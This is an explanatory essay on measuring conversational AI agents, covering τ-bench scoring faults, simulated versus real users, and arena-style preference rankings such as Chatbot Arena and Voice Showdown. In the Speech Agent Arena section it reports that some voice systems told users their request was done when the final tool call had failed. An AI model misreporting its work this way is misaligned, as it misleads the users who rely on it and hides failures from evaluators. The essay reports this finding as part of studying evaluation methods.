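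pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n trials)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. For one attempt, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For four attempts, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. (Simply computing 0.75⁴ gives 0.32, which is too optimistic on average when the success rate comes from a small number of trials.)

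pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any four must include a success. That is a sensible measure for a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but it would be a strange one for a booking service, whose customers each get one attempt.

Averaging pass^k over many tasks also shows how failures are distributed. Suppose one agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds in six of eight trials on every task. Both have an average pass^1 of 0.75, but their pass^4 scores are 0.75 and 0.21. The first agent would be much easier to use safely, since its operator could learn which requests to send to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to reliability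 testing, partly because errors can accumulate over its long dialogues.

### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

A database check is only as accurate as the answer it checks against, even if it seems more objective than a rating. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the intended ability, or fail despite having it. Seven also had scoring that didn't reliably indicate success.

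In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. They made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, which passed 35%.

A few other tasks required the agent to mention certain text from the database, and the program only checked whether that text appeared in the agent's messages. An agent that printed the entire database would pass these too, bringing the totals to 40% and 9.6%.

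The do-nothing result also shows a problem that a better answer key wouldn't fix. When a customer asks for something forbidden, a good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and perhaps offers an alternative. If the program only checks that the database hasn't changed, that agent gets the same score as one that says nothing.

Other faults made good agents fail. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked every task and estimated that wrong answer keys limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. Under one key, the agent had to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, which the customer didn't want. Another key accepted a new booking with no bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, although either was fine.

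The customers' instructions also lacked some necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file would ask to pay with "the credit card", but the key accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on the original and revised tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

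| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last of three models to first on the airline tasks once the tasks were fixed. Anyone who had used the original scores to choose a model for an airline would have ranked it last. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the keys and how much from clearer customers.

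Cuadron and colleagues also found that failures depended mostly on the steps that change the database, which were only 14–18% of all steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the original airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing look-up. The finding is useful for deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation. But it follows partly from the scoring, which compares databases and so can't directly penalise pointless searches or asking the same question three times.

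Researchers still disagree about how many tasks are faulty. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton University, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes a set of the other 26, in which each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

Language models can help find a benchmark's faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two models the transcripts of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key. The models first checked whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's request, and attributed the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had done neither. This method can identify good runs that were marked as failures, but it can't find bad runs that passed because the models were given only failed runs.

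Checking for undeserved passes is easier because it only requires running an agent that does nothing. The benchmark *MultiVerse* (November 2026) reports that such an agent passed none of its 397 tasks.

### Later versions and scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which the customer has tools too. An agent fixing a phone fault, for instance, has to guide the customer through some of the steps. Agents did significantly worse when they had to do this than when they worked without a user, which suggests that part of the difficulty is in the conversation itself. However, according to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench kept the faulty airline and shop tasks.

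Sierra released the next version in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) says the new version includes corrections from users, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. The new version also adds banking tasks, for which the agent has to search a collection of 698 documents. Sierra says each of these tasks requires information from 18.6 documents on average.

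Sierra's *τ-voice* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the best text models completed about 85% of tasks on a single attempt, while the best voice system had risen from 30% to 67% in about eight months. These scores predate the strongest models of December 2026. A model that averages 85% may also be very inconsistent. Its pass^4, the chance of completing a task on all four of four attempts, could be anywhere from 52% to 85%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

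Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks have changed and papers use different models to play the customer. Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. A simulated customer may also be easier or harder to serve than a real one, and at least one study has tested this by having people play the customer.

### The Speech Agent Arena

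None of these τ-bench scores include anyone's opinion of the conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) measures both task success and preference, with real people as the users. Participants have a live spoken conversation with each of two unidentified systems, following the same scenario both times, and then choose the system they preferred. The system has to use tools in 15 of the 35 scenarios, such as ordering takeout, and only has to talk in the other 20, such as asking about opening hours.

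The votes produce an Elo rating, where a higher number means people prefer the system more often. For scenarios with tools, Artificial Analysis also reports the share of conversations in which the system completed the request through the correct final tool call. It leaves out conversations where the participant departed from the instructions or where nobody could verify the result. The table shows the published results for several systems, with dashes where the announcement gives no figure.

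| System | Preference (Elo) | Task success | Delay before speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview, Minimal | 1,046 | 74.6% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview, High | 1,014 | – | – |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | – | – |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | 89.4% | – |
| ElevenLabs Agents | 937 | 90.5% | – |
| GPT-Realtime-2, High | 914 | 89.8% | 1.14 s |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | – | 1.54 s |
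| GPT-Realtime-2.1, High | – | 91.5% | – |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, High | – | 94.7% | – |

The system that people liked best failed about a quarter of its tasks, nearly five times the failure rate of the system that completed the most. ElevenLabs Agents completed 90.5% of its tasks, but on the usual Elo scale, people would choose the best-liked system over it about 65% of the time. The best-liked system cost $1.50 per hour of input audio to run, compared with $4.80 for Grok Voice and $10.75 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 High.

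Artificial Analysis reviewed conversations and found that the most popular systems tended to respond quickly, sound natural and make fewer odd noises. Systems that started speaking sooner generally got higher ratings. The systems also differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that speed raised the ratings.

In some conversations, the system sounded as though it had completed the request when the final tool call had failed. A participant who is told that their takeout is on its way has no reason to give the system a lower rating. A real customer would notice when the food didn't arrive, but the participant's order isn't real, so they never learn that the call failed.

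The results don't show how often people preferred a failed conversation to a successful one. The Elo rating also includes votes on the 20 scenarios without tools, where the favourite may have done very well. To settle this, Artificial Analysis would need to report the votes for pairs in which one system completed the task and the other didn't. The participants were paid and screened, and outsiders can't repeat the test because almost all the scenarios are private. Even so, a gap of 20 percentage points in task success is too large to treat preference as a substitute for checking the outcome.

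### What each measure leaves out

Task success doesn't measure how good the solution was or how much effort it took. Walker and colleagues point out that kappa is no higher when a system suggests an express train instead of a slow one. Task success also doesn't measure what the customer thinks of the company afterwards. Braggaar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pavone and colleagues in which customers blamed the company more than the chatbot when things went badly, so a system that completes the task in an irritating way could still lose the company business.

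Call length and number of turns measure effort, not what the effort achieved. The cautious Italian system's extra questions made its calls longer, but they also helped more callers get the right information. A developer who tried only to reduce the number of turns would remove those questions.

User satisfaction doesn't reflect problems the user doesn't know about, such as a failed booking. Test users may also not know what they were supposed to achieve. Deriu and colleagues cite work from 2011 in which laboratory participants misjudged whether they had completed their assigned task because they had forgotten parts of it.

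Combining the three in one score doesn't solve the problem, because very different systems can get the same score. With the invented weights from earlier, a train-booking system that always gets the details right but averages six turns and one correction has a performance of 0.5. So does one that averages four turns and no corrections, with a kappa of 0.8. The second system will book some users to the wrong city, so developers should report success separately even if they also use a combined score.

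## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

τ-bench needs someone to play the customer, and people are expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, spent more than $5 on each conversation between a person and an assistant, and about 10 cents on each one with a simulated user.

Recorded conversations are even cheaper, but they can't test interaction, because the user's lines may not fit a new system's replies. Evaluators can avoid this mismatch by showing the system a recorded history and scoring only its next reply, but then the system never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. In some benchmarks, all the user's messages are instead written in advance. This works only if the later messages would suit almost any reply, and Dou and colleagues describe the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow.

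A user simulator is a program that plays the user and responds to what the system says. This prevents mismatched replies, but the results are useful only if real users would have behaved in much the same way.

### Agendas, prompts and trained models

Older simulators follow rules. An agenda-based simulator has a goal, such as a Friday train to Austin, and a list of things it still has to tell the system. If the system offers Boston, a rule adds a rejection and the correct city to the top of the list. These simulators are predictable and keep to their goals, but someone has to write rules for each kind of task. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) notes that early simulators worked with coded meanings, while newer ones write the user's sentences directly.

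Most newer simulators are language models with a prompt that describes a goal and often a persona. In τ-bench, for example, one simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The prompt also describes the customer as detail-oriented. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message.

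Simulated users can resemble real ones much more closely when they are given a description of the user's goal and manner. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how closely simulated users resembled real ones in the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.55 with a full description and 0.16 with none.

Language models are usually trained to be assistants, which may be why they make odd simulated users. Some researchers therefore fine-tune models to write what users would write. In *MIRRORBENCH*, a small model of this kind was rated more human-like than several much larger general models on two of the three measures that used a judge.

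But sounding human is a limited test. The assistant's replies in *MIRRORBENCH* follow the recorded conversation, so a simulator that reacts badly to a mistake doesn't change what happens next. Hathidara and colleagues also say that their vocabulary measures don't fully capture repair. The scores depend on the judge, too. The same GPT-4o simulator scored from about 0.45 to 0.81 with different judges, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score.

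### τ-bench with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play τ-bench's customers. The participants covered all 165 airline and shop tasks three times, with different people each time, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the user.

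The researchers combined their results in the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

- Communication style covers features such as message length, politeness and the use of dashes.
- Information covers how much the user reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.
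- Task outcomes compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Ratings compare the simulator's opinion of the agent with people's.

For each feature of the user's behaviour, the formula is

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value / (simulator's value + people's value)

For example, people used a polite expression such as "please" in 15.3% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The last two scores are 100 minus the average gap, which is measured in percentage points for success and as a percentage of the scale for ratings.

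The table shows the results for three of the simulators. The column for people shows how well the three groups of participants matched one another.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
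| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 for people. Communication style accounts for about two fifths of that gap. Some stylistic features, such as dashes, probably make little difference to a booking agent, so I wouldn't read the index as a direct measure of how misleading a simulator is.

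UserLM-8B, which its developers trained specifically to imitate users, did worse than most of the general models. It sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The other three specialised models also scored below 70.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with these simulators. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed just those, while GPT-4o wrote two full sentences that also explained why it couldn't give an order number.

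The most important difference for recovery is how real and simulated users react to an agent's mistakes. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer said so, refused to confirm the changes and repeated "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer and the agent said a reservation was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. An agent would learn very little from this customer about what it had got wrong.

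Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that simulators generally used less accusatory language than people and changed plan more often. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. But a program counted these reactions by searching every user turn for certain words, whether or not the agent had just made an error. A customer who calmly said "instead" while choosing a different flight could count as changing plan, and "No, Austin" might not count as a reaction at all. So DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 87.6 doesn't show that it handles errors almost as people do.

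A more realistic prompt didn't solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, then tested it on 50 tasks. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Ratings, rewards and satisfaction

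Simulators are also poor at predicting how satisfied a person would be. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% of the scale overall, but slightly lower for task completion. Part of the gap might come from the interface, which showed participants some of the agent's intermediate steps and made the agent seem wordy to some of them.

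τ-bench's own reward didn't predict people's opinions either. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward. Of the conversations that did receive one, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same with and without the reward.

This is good evidence that the reward doesn't measure satisfaction, but it doesn't show that the participants were right about success. Some of τ-bench's answer keys are wrong, and participants couldn't inspect the final database. They could also forget part of their instructions and leave satisfied. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined 45 failed conversations with people on τ-bench's shop tasks and blamed the user alone in 62% of them. In failed conversations with simulated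 users, they blamed the user alone in 40% and the agent alone in 49%.

That difference affects what developers try to fix. A simulator that follows its instructions closely will mostly expose mistakes in the agent's actions. It will be less useful for testing whether the agent notices when a customer has left something out.

### Different simulators, different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues also tested how much the choice of simulator matters by changing only the model playing the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results varied by three or four points between runs, so the true difference may be smaller than nine points. Even so, a developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

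The researchers chose 18 tasks for their study with people, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from none to all five. People in four countries then did four tasks each.

Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%. But when tasks were grouped by their simulated success rate, there were large errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The average gap across all groups, weighted by the number of attempts, was 15.1 points.

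Some of this gap would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. Five failures in five attempts at a task may be due to bad luck, so the success rate on that task would tend to rise in new attempts, just as the rate would tend to fall on a task completed all five times. Running the same simulator again on the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from chance.

That explanation accounts less well for the differences between groups, since everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34.

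| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries. Across all ages, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%, a statistically significant difference that was larger among older people. The average gaps were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but they recruited only White participants for the first group and only Black participants for the second, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

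A correction that brings a simulator closer to one group of users may take it further from another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its results moved 4.9 points closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers but 2.4 points further from those of Standard American English speakers. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty.

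### Why SimulatorArena found better agreement

Dou and colleagues were much more positive. They collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. A language model extracted a profile of each user from the conversation. Profiles could include which mathematical concepts the user understood, what kind of document they wanted, and habits such as message length and how they responded to suggestions.

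GPT-4o played each user in a conversation with the same assistant, and another version of GPT-4o rated the conversation. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these ratings and the human ones, using the best kind of profile for each task. The 27 groups divide each assistant's conversations by problem difficulty or document type.

| What the researchers compared | Tutoring | Documents |
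|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Averages for 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Averages for nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, which is the main result (middle row). The last row, which compares rankings of the assistants, is closer to what a developer choosing one would need. For tutoring, the simulator with a profile ranked the assistants much as people did, but the simulator without a profile matched people's ranking even more closely (0.97).

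For documents, the simulator ranked the assistants poorly, though most of them may have been too close to rank reliably. People gave seven of the nine average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. The Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93, because the simulator correctly gave much lower ratings to the one assistant that people clearly disliked. So these simulators could identify a bad assistant, but the document results give little reason to trust them to choose between good ones.

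Much of the disagreement between Dou and colleagues and the two τ-bench studies comes from measuring different things. A simulator so helpful that it raised every agent's success rate by 14 points would badly overstate how often the agents succeed with people, but it would still rank them correctly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one agent, so their results can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Dou and colleagues reported correlations, which don't show whether the simulated scores were too high.

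The profiles may also have helped in a way that wouldn't carry over to a new assistant. Each one came from a real conversation with the same assistant that the simulator then talked to. If a poor tutor had left someone confused and irritable, the profile could describe a confused and irritable user, who would probably have another bad conversation. To remove this advantage, researchers could test each profile with an assistant that the real user hadn't used, and compare the resulting ranking with other people's ratings.

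The tasks also differ, since a tutor or writing assistant can recover from a vague request over several turns, while a shop agent may respond to one by cancelling the wrong order. Dou and colleagues found that copying only a user's writing style had little effect on agreement with human ratings, which is another reason not to worry too much about the style component of the User-Sim Index.

### Ten deliberate faults

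It's hard to check a simulator against a recording because a new agent may do something the old one didn't, and then no recorded reply is the correct one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tried a different approach in November 2026. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games, and had a simulator play each user. They then repeated the simulations with one deliberate fault and checked whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty version a lower score. The simulated user did one of the following:

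- favoured one agent and excused its errors
- stayed critical even when the agent met the requirements
- approved broken work
- stopped too early
- gave all the requirements at the start
- pursued a different goal
- dropped the user's requirements
- wrote in a contrasting style
- diagnosed problems and suggested fixes for the agent
- switched to another language.

The researchers counted a fault as caught if any measure in a set reliably gave the faulty version a lower score. By this generous standard, the measures from SimulatorArena caught six faults, as did those from SWE-Together, a benchmark for coding agents. Those from VISTA, a simulation toolkit, caught five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none. All four sets missed the simulator that favoured one agent, a serious gap because this fault changed the agents' ranking. VISTA's measures almost always gave higher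 scores to groups of simulated users who approved broken work than to groups who didn't.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' set of measures caught all ten faults. But they also chose the faults, and all eight authors list an affiliation with Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena voting site, so another team should repeat the test with faults it chooses itself. The result is also a little unfair to the User-Sim Index, whose word counts were designed for customer service.

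Detecting a fault across many simulated conversations is much easier than identifying the individual bad ones. When the researchers set a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty simulations, their best measure kept only 10% of the normal ones. Their measures of group behaviour also failed to detect simulated users who stopped too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users did and cutting it short made it look more realistic.

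The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The scores are out of 100, and the overall score is their geometric mean.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Behaviour as a group | Faithfulness to each user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New design with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
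| New design with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most accurately, although it imitated individual users less closely than the two most faithful simulators did. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with one based on real users' reactions. With nine agents and no ties, that means it ordered 30 of the 36 possible pairs correctly. The Sonnet 5 simulator's correlation was 0.44, or 26 pairs. A developer who wants to compare agents should therefore check a simulator's ranking directly rather than rely on how realistic it is.

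Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the two rankings disagree, the simulated one isn't a safe basis for choosing an agent.

### Recovery with difficult users

An over-cooperative simulator can make a system look better at recovering from misunderstandings than it is. The simulator gives clear and complete information, so fewer misunderstandings arise. When one does, the simulator may write "I'm sorry for the confusion, I'd like to go to Austin, not Boston, on Friday." A real user is more likely to say "No, Austin" or "wrong city". A system that could recover only from the longer correction would do well in the simulation but badly with real users.

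Simulation can also underestimate how often a system would succeed with real users. If the simulated user politely accepts the train to Boston, the system gets no chance to correct its mistake and fails the task. It might have succeeded with a real user who objected.

Ratings from such a user are no more helpful. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' examples, the simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", even though the researchers hadn't added any fault to it.

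Mayr and colleagues simulated deliberately difficult users as well as ordinary ones. Their *ChatChecker* software generates both kinds of persona, has GPT-4o play them, and uses GPT-4o again to look for breakdowns, which are points where the conversation becomes hard to continue. They ran five sets of ten conversations with each kind of user. With an assistant that helps people set goals, the average number of breakdowns per set rose from 4.2 with ordinary users to 30.8 with difficult ones. With a tourist information system, it rose only from 22.6 to 25.2, a difference well within the variation between sets.

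Breakdowns per system turn also rose, from 0.03 to 0.13, so longer conversations don't fully explain the first result. But the detector is unreliable, and disagreed with human annotators about a third of the time on English test data. It might also count a breakdown against the system when the user had made the conversation impossible, although the researchers say a manual check confirmed that the difficult users had exposed relevant problems.

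Difficult personas help find failures that polite ones never trigger. They can't show how often those failures would happen in real use, because nobody knows what share of customers behave like them. A developer could estimate that share from real conversations, or at least report results for ordinary and difficult users separately.

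## What do real users' votes and behaviour show?

Real users bring their own goals to a chatbot, such as planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet, while simulated customers and paid participants work towards goals that someone else gave them. When a reply doesn't help, real users often react, perhaps by pressing the thumbs-down button, rephrasing the request or leaving. Developers can collect these reactions cheaply and in huge numbers, but most have more than one possible cause.

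| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High star rating or thumbs-up | The reply was good | The user liked the tone and missed a mistake |
| Long session | The user was interested | The system kept misunderstanding |
| Return visit | The system helped last time | The problem is still there |
| Sudden departure | The user gave up | The user got the answer |
| Rephrased request | The first reply was wrong | The user changed their mind |
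| Complaint | The reply was bad | The system rightly refused |

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize competitions, which began in 2016, let university teams test open-domain chatbots on real customers. People in the United States who said "Let's chat" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, reached one of the chatbots without knowing which. Afterwards, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about talking to that chatbot again. The long-term goal was a chatbot that could keep a conversation engaging for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4.

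Longer conversations didn't always get higher ratings. In the 2020 final, Emory University's winning chatbot averaged 3.81 in conversations of about seven and a half minutes. The 2021 winner, from the Czech Technical University, averaged 3.28 in conversations nearly twice as long, at about 14 minutes. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the finals used appointed judges who weren't the same each year.

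Customers' ratings were also hard to interpret. One star could mean that the chatbot was dull, that Alexa had misheard the customer or that they had started the chat by accident. Amazon's researchers therefore tracked other measures too, such as how often replies were incoherent and how many topics a chatbot could discuss.

Conversation length can be misleading in a similar way. Someone who wants to discuss films might spend ten turns trying to get a chatbot to stop talking about sport. A turn count would not distinguish this from ten turns of enjoyable conversation, so an evaluator has to look at what happened during those turns.

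### Turning votes into a ranking

The best-known source of real users' opinions is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees replies from two unidentified models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Like the paid raters in ACUTE-Eval, voters compare two systems, but they ask their own questions.

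Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares this to its original use in ranking sports teams. Every competitor has a strength, and

chance that voters prefer A to B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. This is fairer than ranking models by win rate, because some models face tougher opponents. It can also compare two models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Both odds are 1.5 to 1, so the predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which means voters should prefer A about 69% of the time.

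The published ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which the same formula becomes

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly report on the ranking, gives the ratings for 16–22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. For this 24-point gap, the formula predicts that about 53 of 100 people choosing between the two would choose Gemini, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53.

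The order of closely ranked models can be uncertain even after many votes. In early September, IT之家 reported that the top two models were two points apart. Their margins of error were five and four points, although the second model had more than 72,000 votes.

The formula also gives each model a single strength score, whatever the question. If voters prefer one model for code and another for poetry, the ranking depends partly on how many people ask for each.

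### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data from about two million votes to argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's ranking favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models in the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, first criticises private testing. A company could enter several versions of a model under disguised names and publish only the score of the one it chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of that year.

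Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions of the model being scored are identical. If a company enters 27 copies of one model, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

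Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. Arena's stronger argument was that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is a small difference in votes, but it would have moved the fourth model up to second in the November 2026 ranking.

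Arena also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It promised to state this rule more clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

Private testing also lets companies find versions that voters actually prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, but the public may not get the version that wins votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

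The second complaint was about data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Arena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings it to 38.6%.

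To see whether Arena data helped, the researchers trained models on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. The result shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the test doesn't measure how much a model would gain in real votes.

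### Voice Showdown and corrections for style

Like other human ratings, votes can favour longer replies, and they can also favour headings and bullet points. Since 2024, Arena has offered a correction that adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that voters prefer A = difference in log strength + length weight × difference in length + format weight × difference in formatting

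The program estimates the weights and the strengths together from the votes. The corrected ranking predicts how people would vote if both replies had the same length and format.

The correction can change the order. Voice Showdown, which Scale AI launched in March 2026, collects votes during people's own spoken conversations with chatbots. VentureBeat reports these ratings for the three best speech-to-speech systems:

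| System | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 |

After the rankings were corrected for length, Gemini fell from a tie for first place to third. But extra length is sometimes useful, for instance when one reply includes a warning that the other reply leaves out. The correction applies equally to useful detail and padding, so developers need to see the rankings with and without it.

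Voice Showdown offers a second, anonymous reply to fewer than 5% of a user's prompts. The user votes for one reply and continues with the model that gave it, so they have a reason to vote honestly. The users mostly come from Scale's pool of more than 500,000 annotators, so they may not be typical, but their conversations are more varied than most scripted tests. The conversations span over 60 languages and include background noise and unfinished sentences.

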